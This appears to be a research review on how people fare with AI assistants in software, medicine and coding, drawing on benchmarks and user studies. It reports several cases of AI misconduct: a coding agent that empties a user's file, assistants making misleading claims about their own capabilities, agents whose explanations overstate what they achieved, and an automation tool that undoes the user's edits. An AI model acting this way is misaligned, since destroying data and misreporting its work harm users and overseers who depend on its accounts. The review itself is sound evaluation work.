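The rate varies widely between models. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

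These rates alone do not show how many false answers a user would see, because they cover only the questions a model cannot answer correctly. A model that can answer 90 questions out of 100 and guesses on 59% of the rest gives about six false answers, roughly as many as a model that can answer only 50 and guesses on 11% of the rest. Users of common software may seldom ask questions that the model cannot answer.

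The link to software guidance is indirect for other reasons too. An in-interface assistant that can see the screen or look up the documentation has less need to guess, and one that repeats an outdated help page is wrong without guessing. The AA-Omniscience results give reason to expect that some assistants will invent menu items more readily than others, but they don't measure how often they will do so.

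OpenAI reports a very different figure, 4.2%, for GPT-6 Astra on an internal hallucination benchmark, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also says the newer model makes fewer misleading claims about its own capabilities, which matters in a side panel, where an assistant may offer to change a setting it cannot access. But the 4.2% and the 59% come from different tests of slightly different models, and neither measures how often a user will receive a false instruction.

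### Whether agents explain their actions properly

In agent mode, the user depends on the assistant's account of what it is doing. Patapati (2026), in *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough*, tests these accounts in agents that help blind and visually impaired people, who may have no easy way to check the result. The benchmark, NeXUI, has 225 tasks on 16 interfaces. The agent must act and explain its action at every step. A good explanation matches the action, refers to what is on the page and connects the step to the user's goal. The agent must not announce a change before the page shows it.

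In 43 of the tasks, the agent should also stop and ask the user before taking an important final action. For example, it may fill in a payment form but must let the user press the last button.

Patapati tried three of Google's Gemini Flash models on 25 tasks:

| Model | Tasks completed | Explanation score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1 of 25 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 25 | 0.68 |
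| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11 of 25 | 0.74 |

The paper calls even the best explanation score poor, but it is hard to judge how poor. The score combines several qualities, so 0.74 does not mean that 74% of the explanations were true. There is no human score for comparison, and no blind users rated the explanations. The completion figures may understate the models' ability, because the benchmark accepts only one route through each task and the models had no screenshots. All three models are also weaker than the best available now.

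The results show that a model can explain its steps fairly well and still fail most of its tasks. A user who judged Gemini 3.5 Flash by how well it described its actions would have overestimated its work.

### From a wrong position to wrong guidance

None of these tests includes a person who has to follow the advice. They count a model's errors but not the effects on a user, who may notice an error, work around it or do something worse because of it. *Foresee* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of what happens when people follow a system's guidance. Its system uses a headset to draw arrows and boxes over the task and can generate short videos of the next action. Twenty-four people used versions of it for digital painting, a survival game and cocktail making.

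Several participants noticed that the system initially put a target in the wrong place. The system may also use that position in the video that demonstrates the action, so the arrow and the video show the user the same wrong place.

The system's logs would not necessarily show when it picked the wrong control. Of 1,235 requests for images and videos, including some from development, 41 failed. Most of those failures involved recognising the target or action, or invalid coordinates. But the logs count any finished job as a success, so a video that pointed to the wrong brush would count as one.

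Sun and colleagues propose checking that the named control exists and that the indicated point lies inside it before showing the guidance. If the check fails, the system could show instructions that a person has reviewed instead. This would catch many invented controls and stray highlights, but not the bad sort instruction, because the Sort command exists.

People dealt with the errors in different ways. One participant made up for a misplaced cue by remembering an earlier, correct example. Another compared the pictures with the text and with common sense, while a third trusted the system by default. In the game, many participants followed the boxes and arrows and overlooked the text beside them, so they might have missed a written correction next to a bad highlight. In a six-person pilot study, three participants stopped using a feature for recovering from mistakes after it gave them unsuitable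 steps.

Participants still made mistakes when the guidance pointed to the right place. In the painting task and the game, an experimenter could step in through the system when a participant couldn't find a target, though Sun and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Despite this help, painters who had only written steps, pictures and an on-screen cue for where to act at each step completed 47% of the steps correctly with no recorded error. They got the other steps wrong, left them out or had to correct them. The figure was 83% for painters who also had videos and previews of what could go wrong, such as drawing the sun on the background layer and being unable to move it later. However, each group had only eight painters, and the researchers found no significant difference when they pooled all three tasks.

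## Experiments with people working in unfamiliar software

In four small experiments, the largest with 20 participants, people were given an assistant and a task to finish in a program. Some assistants wrote out steps in a chat window, while others changed the page itself or fully automated the work. The results therefore offer some evidence on whether users do better when an assistant shows them a control than when it only names it.

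### Better advice, but no finished tasks

In 2024, Khurana and colleagues compared SoftAIBot with a plain chatbot. SoftAIBot looked up the software's documentation and suggested better ways to word questions. Each of the 16 participants did four tasks over a video call, two with each assistant, while thinking aloud. One task was to predict sales from income in Excel with a linear regression, and another was to build an animated project timeline in PowerPoint. Seven participants used the two programs often, so some knew the software well and were unfamiliar only with the features they needed for the tasks.

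The experimenter compared the advice, and then each participant's work, with a correct sequence of steps.

| | Plain chatbot | SoftAIBot |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the advice, PowerPoint | 37.5% | 64.4% |
| Accuracy of the advice, Excel | 45.0% | 65.7% |
| Share of the task completed, PowerPoint | 35% | 45% |
| Share of the task completed, Excel | 40% | 55% |

The advice improved significantly in both programs, but task completion did not (p = 0.28 for PowerPoint and 0.07 for Excel), and no participant finished any task.

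Even the better advice was wrong too often for a long task. If 65% of the necessary instructions are right and errors are independent, the chance of getting five right in a row is about 12%. At 45%, it is about 2%. An assistant could therefore improve from 45% to 65% and still leave most people stuck at some point in a five-step task.

Documentation may still help users. Completion in Excel rose by 15 percentage points, and a study of 16 people can easily miss a real improvement of that size. The reported statistics also don't match the test the paper describes, a paired test that compares each person's two results and has 15 degrees of freedom for 16 people. The paper reports between 26.6 and 29.9 degrees of freedom for completion and for the accuracy of participants' work. Those values fit a test that treats the two sets of results as coming from different people, which is usually less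 able to detect a difference. However, the raters belonged to the team that built SoftAIBot, and independent raters might have found a smaller improvement in the advice.

Participants overrated the advice. For the PowerPoint tasks, 12 of the 16 thought SoftAIBot's help was accurate, and eight thought the same of the plain chatbot, which was wrong more often than right. This difference in opinion was not statistically significant.

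Trust did differ in PowerPoint, where 14 participants trusted SoftAIBot and only four trusted the plain chatbot, but there was no significant difference in Excel. The interviews suggest that people were responding largely to the layout of SoftAIBot's answers, though they may also have sensed that its advice was better. Most assumed that SoftAIBot was right because its answer was well formatted. One participant trusted it partly because they could find all the steps it referred to. This is a sensible way to catch invented controls, but it doesn't catch a real control that is wrong for the task.

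Many participants also had trouble asking for help. Eleven struggled because they did not know the program's terms for what they wanted, and ten began with a general question such as how to animate in PowerPoint. Four pasted in the whole task. The two who broke the task down and asked about each part got the answers they needed. SoftAIBot's suggestions were supposed to teach this, but only five people used them, and others said it was quicker to try again in their own words.

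### The Zigzag option

One participant wanted a shape to travel down a slide and back up, "almost like a zigzag". The plain chatbot gave six steps, which included opening More Motion Paths from PowerPoint's Animations tab, scrolling down, selecting the zigzag option and clicking OK. The participant could not find it. "I am not sure why all the burden of [finding] came to me," they said.

Khurana and colleagues present this as a hallucinated menu option, but it does exist in some versions of PowerPoint. Indezine, a website about PowerPoint, lists Zigzag among the motion paths that come with PowerPoint 2013 and 2016. Microsoft's *Add a motion path animation effect* gives the same route through More Motion Paths. The menus vary between versions, and PowerPoint 2011 for Mac grouped its motion paths differently, according to Indezine. Khurana and colleagues do not name the participant's version.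 The option may have been missing from it, or the participant may not have scrolled far enough.

An option missing from the user's version of the software is as useless to them as one the model made up, but the two errors need different fixes. The first requires telling the model which version is open, and the second requires checking that the control exists. Six participants suspected that the assistant had not taken their version into account, and in this case they may have been right. The example also shows that these errors are hard to classify, even for researchers with time to examine the program. If the experimenter marked other correct steps as inventions, the plain chatbot's accuracy score is too low.

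Participants noticed when they could not find a control, but many drew the wrong conclusion. Ten of the 16 could not match faulty instructions to anything in the program and formed a false idea of its menus. Some blamed themselves, including one person who could not apply a formula but thought the step might well be correct and attributed the trouble to not using Excel regularly. The participant who had searched for Zigzag said, "I [will] doubt myself before doubting AI." Only three people recognised that a language model does not always give facts.

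A user who blames a failed step on her own inexperience learns nothing about the assistant, even though she has just seen it fail, so experience may not correct misplaced trust. Participants did have some reason to doubt themselves, because they also failed to find controls that existed. But not everyone blamed themselves, and nine participants began to doubt the plain chatbot, whose answers they found vague and hard to apply.

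### Guided steps against full automation

Participants in the 2024 experiment had asked for pictures showing where to look, and in 2025 Khurana and colleagues provided them. Twenty people each did two tasks with GuidedCopilot, which gave illustrated steps, and two with the fully automatic AutoCopilot, working in Google Sheets and Figma. Nobody had used Figma before, but nine people often used spreadsheets. One Sheets task was to colour all quantities above 40 and then fetch the matching product names from another sheet. One Figma task was to design a login page with a button leading to a product page.

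| | AutoCopilot | GuidedCopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task completed, Sheets | 35% | 88.5% |
| Share of the task completed, Figma | 20% | 55% |
| Accuracy of the completed part, Sheets | 12% | 82% |
| Accuracy of the completed part, Figma | 5% | 40% |
| People who finished, Sheets | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| People who finished, Figma | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Trial-and-error attempts | 192 | 89 |

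These gaps are far too large to be chance. About three-quarters of the trial-and-error attempts with AutoCopilot, or roughly 144, involved undoing something it had done wrong. With GuidedCopilot, only about 13 of the 89 attempts involved correcting automation, and more than half were refinements, such as resizing a shape. Six people abandoned AutoCopilot entirely. One of them, a computer science professional, had wanted a simple page with a username and password, but AutoCopilot kept putting back things the participant had removed.

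Much of the gap probably comes from how the researchers built AutoCopilot. They instructed it to attempt full automation for every request, so it could not return a task that was too hard for it to the user. It also had to find a single ready-made function for each request, so it could fail on requests with several parts. The researchers left such failures in to mirror the performance of real products. They also chose tasks that needed several separate operations, such as colouring the large quantities and fetching the product names, and this kind of assistant is weakest at those tasks. A present-day agent that takes one step, checks the result and then plans the next would not have this weakness.

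AutoCopilot also lacked GuidedCopilot's pictures and did not let people correct details before anything ran. Khurana and colleagues say they did not test these features separately. People may have done better with GuidedCopilot because they kept control, or because it attempted less and therefore had less to get wrong, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

So the completion figures are better evidence of how hard it is to recover from an agent's failure than of how often agents fail now. Participants with AutoCopilot could still do the work by hand, and nearly half of them used spreadsheets often, yet on average they completed only about a third of the Sheets tasks. They had to work out what the assistant had done before they could correct it, and 13 people said they felt less in control in Sheets because they could not tell whether the results were accurate. Better agents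 will fail less often, but users who have only seen them succeed may be no better prepared to recover from a failure.

Six people still preferred full automation with AutoCopilot, most of them men who worked in computer science. One said he did not care how to draw shapes in Figma and could improve a template himself. That is a reasonable choice for someone who can see what is wrong with the template. About half of the newcomers reused what they had learned from the guided steps in later tasks. Someone who has drawn a frame and linked a button by hand is more likely to notice when an assistant does it wrongly, though the researchers did not test this.

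One participant who could not find the lookup function, even with GuidedCopilot's pictures, suggested marking the place on the page with "click here". The researchers explored this idea with another ten people, who were asked to add a moon and its reflection to a scene in Photoshop. Short clips inside the program showed the next action, and the written steps skipped anything the user had already done. All ten people found the clips helpful. The researchers had prepared the clips in advance, and one of them watched each session and chose which to play. The sessions therefore show that people like accurate guidance in the right place, but they don't show how people would respond to a model's mistakes. The study also had no comparison group working without clips.

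### Help placed in the page

*Beyond Chat and Clicks*, from April 2026, compares help inside a web page with help beside it. Its assistant, DOMSteer, can highlight and rearrange parts of a page and add tooltips and controls. Before building it, the researchers watched nine newcomers use two data tools and recorded 159 moments when someone got stuck. In 40, the person did not understand what something on the screen was. In 31, they knew what they wanted but could not find it. In the rest, they did not know how to do something, why something had happened, what to do next or whether the tool could do the job. Only about one in five difficulties was a search for a control, which limits how much highlights alone can help.

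Twelve other people then took part in the main experiment, using DataVoyager, which makes charts from a data table, and TensorFlow Playground, a web page for trying out small neural networks. Each person used DOMSteer with one tool and the side panel of ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, with the other. They did four tasks with each tool, such as finding the most fuel-efficient car in a list or a data point that a network had classified wrongly. The researchers also ran Atlas's agent mode on the same eight tasks six times, without any participants.

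| | DOMSteer | Atlas side panel | Atlas agent mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the tasks | 12 people | The same 12 people | The agent alone |
| Correct | 100% | 91.7% | 79.2% |
| Average time per task | 182 seconds | 242 seconds | Faster than both |

Each percentage covers 48 attempts, so there were no wrong answers with DOMSteer, about four with the side panel and about ten in agent mode. The time saved with DOMSteer was statistically significant, but its advantage in accuracy over the side panel was not (p = 0.156). If the two were equally accurate, four errors spread at random over their 96 attempts would all occur with the same assistant about 12% of the time. The paper reports a significant accuracy advantage for DataVoyager on its own, based on 24 attempts with each assistant, but no similar advantage for TensorFlow Playground.

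In the fuel economy task, some participants answered wrongly even though the side panel usually gave good advice, which was to sort the cars by miles per gallon. The sort icon was small and had no label, and participants struggled to find it while reading instructions elsewhere on the screen. Some made a chart of all the cars without managing to sort it. They did not realise that the chart continued below the visible part, so they chose the best car they could see, such as the Audi 5000S.

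Another task was to count the European cars with four cylinders and more than 100 horsepower. When participants asked for the answer outright, the side panel could give a number and a long account of how it had worked this out and how to check it. Two participants found the checking steps hard to follow in the program. The number was wrong, and some participants accepted it because the reasoning was so detailed. This happened to at most two people, so laboratory work on explanations is needed to estimate how common the problem is. It does show how an explanation can fail when the user can read it but cannot act on it.

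DOMSteer's help differed from the side panel's in more than where it appeared. DOMSteer usually changed how the page looked or worked, and participants still had to read the answer from the program's own data. The side panel could give an answer directly, so a user could answer wrongly without touching the chart. Part of DOMSteer's advantage may come from making people do the task themselves, which a side panel could also do if it didn't give answers.

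DOMSteer also had the benefit of a handbook of 120 pieces of help, which it generates in advance for each website. The researchers chose that number after trials on the same two tools. Users could preview a suggestion, remove it or choose another. A professional program with a crowded interface and many similar icons would be a harder test.

The perfect score also doesn't show that DOMSteer always marked the right control. In a technical test on 101 difficulties from the first group of newcomers, nearly all its scripts ran without an error, but a script that highlighted the wrong button would also have passed. Another AI model separately rated how well the help solved each problem, with an average of about 8.4 out of 10. DOMSteer places its help by finding the page element whose description is closest in meaning to that of the intended element, and this match may be wrong.

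The agent scored 79.2% with nobody checking its work. A user watching it might have caught some of the ten errors or accepted them all. The agents in use at the end of 2026 are also stronger than the one in this experiment. Still, this agent was faster than people with either kind of help and wrong more often, so users would have to spend some of the time it saved on checking its work.

### Guidance for people who use screen readers

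On-screen highlights don't help people who can't see them. *From Struggle to Success* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes AskEase, an assistant for people who use a screen reader, a program that reads the screen aloud and lets them navigate by keyboard. The user presses a shortcut and asks a question. AskEase sends GPT-5 a screenshot with the selected element outlined in red, details of the open window, relevant documentation and the recent conversation. The answer is a numbered list of keyboard actions. The question window then closes, and the user moves through the steps with shortcuts while staying in the document.

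If a step fails, the user can press another shortcut to get help with it. AskEase then also sends a record of the keys the user pressed and the words the screen reader spoke, so the model can determine whether the user pressed the wrong keys or pressed the right ones and nothing happened. In one of the paper's examples, a student wants page numbers at the bottom left in Word. Her screen reader announces the choices only as numbered styles, with no mention of left or right, and AskEase identifies the one she needs.

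Chen and colleagues tested AskEase with 12 blind people aged 21 to 44. Half worked in Word and half in Excel, on features they were unlikely to know. Each person did two tasks with AskEase and two with their usual tools, and had 20 minutes for each pair. For their usual tools, eight people used a chat assistant, three used search engines, and one, a software developer, used a coding agent.

Participants completed 18 of 24 tasks with AskEase, compared with six of 24 with their usual tools. Nine people completed more tasks with AskEase, two completed the same number and one completed fewer. The difference is large for such a small group and statistically significant. Participants also reported less effort and frustration with AskEase.

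The comparison does not show which of AskEase's features accounted for the difference. AskEase had access to the screen and the documentation and could answer in keyboard commands, while the usual tools typically did none of this unless the user arranged it. Only two participants told their usual tool that they used a screen reader or asked for instructions that did not depend on sight. The others often received directions for a mouse. One person did not name the program she was using and got instructions for three or four different ones. An ordinary chat assistant with a good standing instruction might close part of the gap. Three people also stopped early with their usual tools, one after little more than two minutes.

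AskEase made mistakes too. It suggested that one participant press Ctrl+1, a shortcut that another program was already using. He recognised the conflict, mentioned it in his next question and got a better suggestion. It gave another participant a formula for calculating ages that referred to the wrong cell, probably because the cells were too small to read in the screenshot. He seems to have noticed the error, because he later asked why a cell was not calculating the age correctly.

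A third participant wanted every number in an ID column to have seven digits, with leading zeros where needed. She asked how to make them all "start with 0", and the assistant interpreted this as a request to add one zero to each number. An ID of 4512 would become 04512 instead of 0004512. The result starts with a zero, as she asked, so someone who did not know the required format would have no reason to object.

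Two of the researchers, both beginners with the screen reader, also tried AskEase on 45 tasks in 12 Windows programs with the display switched off. They completed 18 tasks using only the first set of instructions, and up to three requests for further help brought the total to 43. One of the two failures was drawing a circle in Paint, which needs a mouse. When they tried to turn on the "Do Not Track" setting in Chrome, AskEase described menu paths that did not exist.

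The first answer was insufficient for 27 of the 45 tasks, and the researchers recovered from nearly all of these failures by asking again. But they knew what a finished task looked like. A newcomer would probably not ask again if a formula returned a believable but wrong age.

The developer with the coding agent did better without AskEase. He completed both Excel tasks in under eight minutes, faster than anyone else in the study, and never opened Excel. But the agent emptied his file along the way, and he had to duplicate the file by hand before he could continue. He knew how to recover, but a beginner with no other copy might have lost the file.

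### Fewer mistakes, or less searching?

The four experiments differ in too many ways for their success rates to be compared. Any conclusion drawn from them together about the position of help depends on what else changed when the position did.

| Assistant | Where the help appeared | Compared with | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftAIBot | Text in a chat window | A plain chatbot in the same kind of window | Documentation and suggested wordings |
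| GuidedCopilot | Text and pictures in a side panel | Full automation | How much the assistant attempted, and whether users could correct it |
| DOMSteer | In the page | A side panel | Preparation for each website, and fewer ready-made answers |
| AskEase | Spoken steps inside the program | Participants' usual tools | Sight of the screen, documentation and keyboard instructions |

Only DOMSteer compared guidance shown on the screen with guidance beside it. The on-screen guidance clearly saved time and may also have prevented mistakes, although about four errors are too few to be sure.

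The fuel economy task suggests how this could happen. Searching for a control is tiring, and people who do not find it may settle for something else, such as the part of a chart they can see. For these users, less searching means fewer mistakes. Similarly, participants in the 2024 experiment often failed to carry out correct instructions because they could not find the menus. So there is fair reason to think that a highlight reduces errors as well as effort when the advice is right.

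There is no such evidence for wrong advice, because none of the four experiments tested an overlay that pointed to the wrong place. DOMSteer's participants made no errors, so their results could not show how people respond to a bad highlight. A researcher chose the clips in the Photoshop sessions.

Users may be more likely to follow a wrong highlight than a wrong written instruction, because a highlight spares them the search that can reveal that a control is missing. In the 2024 experiment, participants who couldn't find a control often blamed themselves, but a few became suspicious. However, a highlight also draws the user's attention to the control and its label before she clicks, so someone who knows a little about the program might notice that it is the wrong one.

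An experiment could settle this by showing one group a wrong step in a side panel and another group the same wrong step as a highlight, then counting how many people in each group follow it. It would need to be larger than any of these four. Reliably distinguishing between 70% and 85% of people following the wrong step would take about 120 decisions on wrong steps per group. If each participant met three planted errors, that would mean at least 40 people per group, and probably more, because a person who misses one error is likely to miss the next.

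## Experiments with programmers and doctors using assistants in their work tools

The newcomers to office and design software often followed bad advice because they didn't know the program. Professionals can draw on knowledge of their subject, such as what a customer owes, and of the software, such as what a sort command does to the rows, but they don't always have both. Either would be enough to catch the bad sort if the user stopped to think about it.

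### Doctors checking drafts in their own subject

Many clinics let patients write to their doctor through a website called a patient portal, and an assistant built into the records system may draft the reply. In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check these drafts. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, they asked 20 practising primary care doctors to review and edit 18 drafts, four of which contained serious errors. One draft got a drug's name wrong, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

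In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, doctors over-relied on AI-generated drafts, missing an average of about 67% of the wrong ones. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the wrong drafts without any edits. Only one doctor corrected all four wrong drafts.

These figures also show that doctors often edited a draft without correcting its error. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, but no more than nine sent any one of these drafts unedited. So for every error, at least four doctors edited the draft and left the mistake in.

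In the survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. These views had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts were sound.

The study did not compare doctors by how much they knew about medicine or the software. But all of them were practising doctors, so they probably knew the signs of a blood clot and did not apply that knowledge to the draft. All of them worked from AI drafts, and doctors who write their own replies also make mistakes. The results therefore show how many errors the doctors missed, but not how many more errors there were because of the assistant.

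Doctors seem to be more selective in ordinary practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that doctors in live pilots used few of the AI drafts, and that nearly all drafts needed editing before they could be sent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply from scratch.

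### Radiologists with more and less experience

Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists with different amounts of expertise. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how the 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

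| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups in this study differed in their knowledge of the subject, and that knowledge helped. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. When the suggestion was right, the three groups scored almost the same, so a hospital could use a good assistant for months without noticing which of its staff could manage without it.

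The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones but has no baseline for radiologists working alone, so they may have made some of the wrong ratings anyway. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals whose accuracy fell significantly below baseline when the AI's recommendations were wrong. The review also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than others.

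### Programmers writing secure code

For a programmer building a login page, the subject includes security, and the software includes the programming language and its libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. Security flaws are often silent errors, because a program can do everything its author wanted and still let an attacker in.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 33 people an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model, and had another 14 work without one. Most participants were students. On four of the five tasks, a smaller share of people wrote secure code with the assistant than without it. When encrypting text, for example, 21% of people with the assistant wrote secure code, compared with 43% of those without it. When adding a record to a database, the shares were 36% and 50%. Yet people with the assistant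 rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did.

The statistics are less clear than the paper's summary suggests. After the researchers controlled for participants' backgrounds, the assistant's overall effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). Never having taken a security class was associated with a drop in security of about the same size (p = 0.049).

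Participants with security experience also copied less of the assistant's output on two tasks. For encryption they copied 9%, compared with 22% among those without it, and for the database 7%, compared with 25%. There was little or no difference on the other three tasks. Knowledge of the programming language may have mattered too. One participant who was very weak at JavaScript said, "I trusted the machine to know more than I did." But the paper did not compare participants by how well they knew each language.

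Two later studies with newer models found no significant effect on security. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers build part of a web application with user accounts. Each developer used no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini, or the paid version. The researchers scored each program on five common weaknesses, such as storing passwords unsafely. More experienced programmers scored significantly higher, but neither version of Gemini had a significant effect. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. Programming experience also mixes the two kinds of knowledge, since years of work teach people both their tools and the usual ways programs get attacked.

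Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, asked 44 professional developers whether they had used the relevant library before and, separately, how familiar they were with the security protocol behind it. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and one without AI. One task was to set up a secure connection to a server. The other was to get a user's permission to count the unread messages in their Gmail inbox.

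| | With Copilot | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Working programs, connection task | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Average time, connection task | 14 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Working programs, Gmail task | 20 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Average time, Gmail task | 23 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Fully secure programs, both tasks | 0 | 0 |

Copilot did not make the code measurably less secure, but it doubled the number of working Gmail programs. All of those programs were insecure, and people are far more likely to deploy a program if it works.

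Developers who had used the connection library before were significantly more likely to get the Gmail program working, as were more experienced programmers. Familiarity with the security protocol made no significant difference. Nobody wrote a fully secure program, so the experiment could not show whether knowing the library or the protocol helps people write one. Developers who knew the library chose outdated or unspecified security standards somewhat less often, but this could be due to chance.

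The library's design protected the developers better than their own knowledge did. The library checks a server's certificate, a kind of digital identity card, unless the programmer replaces that check. Of the 44 developers, 41 left it in place. Programmers have to add a further check that the certificate belongs to the server they meant to contact, and none of the developers did so, with or without Copilot.

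Few developers noticed anything wrong, although the researchers had told them beforehand that security would count. After each task, the developers rated how far they agreed that they had solved it securely. They disagreed after only 11 of the 88 tasks, three with Copilot and eight without, and the difference was not significant.

### Knowing about a risk and asking about it

Only two of the 44 developers in Mousavi and colleagues' study deliberately raised security with Copilot, and both had rated themselves as highly familiar with it. One got code that would accept any certificate, asked Copilot to double-check it, and received a corrected version. The other asked for a security review, got sensible advice about storing credentials, and ended the task without acting on it.

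The researchers later added a request for a security review to 38 of the saved chats. Copilot then corrected 13 of 14 outdated or unspecified connection standards, but it missed several flaws in the Gmail programs. Users who can't name a flaw may therefore still benefit from asking for a general security review, if they think to ask.

Even programmers who know the security risks often don't think to raise them when asking an assistant for code. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 software engineers about security and then watched 14 of them code with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks did not mention security, and none of the 14 mentioned it in their first request, even though some had just described the relevant weakness in the interview.

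Two of 14 participants caught a security problem. One noticed that the AI's code accepted whatever user ID came with a request, so anyone could change another person's profile. The other asked the AI whether any concerns remained and learned of a risk he had not considered. The remaining 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

Bappy and colleagues conclude that experience did not reliably predict who would do well. This is weak evidence that expertise doesn't help, because two successes are too few to show a pattern and nobody in the study had more than five years' experience. The gap between what people said in the interview and what they asked for minutes later is more convincing. Similarly, a user who asks an assistant in an office program how to share a file may know all about privacy settings and still think only about getting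 the file to a colleague.

### Learning an unfamiliar library

A person who knows the subject but not the software can learn the software by using it, unless the assistant does so much of the work that little is left to learn from. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, research connected to the AI company Anthropic, where Tamkin works. All 52 participants used Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, although 29 had been coding for seven years or more.

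Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and were told to work as fast as they could. They had to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, then a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. All participants could search the web, and half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without using AI.

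The assistant saved little time. Participants averaged about 23 minutes with it and 25 without, according to The Decoder, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.39). The time limit may hide part of the benefit, because four people without the assistant ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with it finished. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the assistant did save a significant amount of time. But some of the unaided participants had struggled with basic Python, so Shen and Tamkin added hints on basic Python for the main study.

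On the quiz, people who had used the assistant averaged about 50%, and the others averaged about 65% (p = 0.01). The paper reports this as a 17% difference, but the gap of 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15 percentage points. People without the assistant did better on average at every level of coding experience, so knowing Python well did not make up for learning less about Trio.

The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The typical participant ran into three errors without the assistant and one with it. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors taught people how the library worked, which is plausible, but they did not test it separately. The assistant could supply correct code for both tasks, so the study doesn't measure over-reliance directly. It suggests, though, that people who rely on an assistant while it is right may be less able to spot its mistakes later.

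Not everyone with the assistant learned less. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of these participants into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
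| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find faults or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The seven people who asked the assistant only about concepts scored about as well as those who had no assistant. They ran into many errors and fixed them on their own. People who kept asking the assistant to check their work scored lowest. They left the thinking to the assistant, although asking for checks looks careful. Retyping the AI's code instead of pasting it took longer and didn't notably change scores.

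The groups are tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. Participants also chose their own way of working, so those who asked good questions may already have understood more.

Other learning trials had conflicting overall results but showed a similar split between users. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that in one set of trials with 1,222 participants, an assistant improved people's immediate work but harmed their later performance without it. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. In a supervised trial with 211 participants, Contractor and Reyes found instead that access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI, and most of that gain remained a week later. The gain came mainly from people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to write text for them lost their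 gains once it was taken away. In these trials too, people chose what to ask for, and those who wanted explanations might have learned more anyway.

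## Experiments on explanations, stated confidence and sources

In the learning trials, people who asked an assistant for explanations often learned more than those who had it do the work. But an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. To measure such effects, researchers keep the answer the same and change what comes with it, such as an explanation, a link or a phrase like "I'm not sure". Most of these experiments use quiz questions, where people can't test an answer by clicking a button and seeing what happens.

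### Explanations and links

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An invented assistant called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Some answers stood alone, while others came with an explanation, three links to sources, or both. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

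| | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

People who saw only an answer agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer probably sounded more plausible. A newcomer to a program may be misled in a similar way if the wrong menu has the more promising name.

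Explanations raised agreement with Theta by 11 percentage points when it was right and by about five when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. The evidence is weaker for wrong answers, because a five-point gap between two sets of 308 answers could easily be due to chance.

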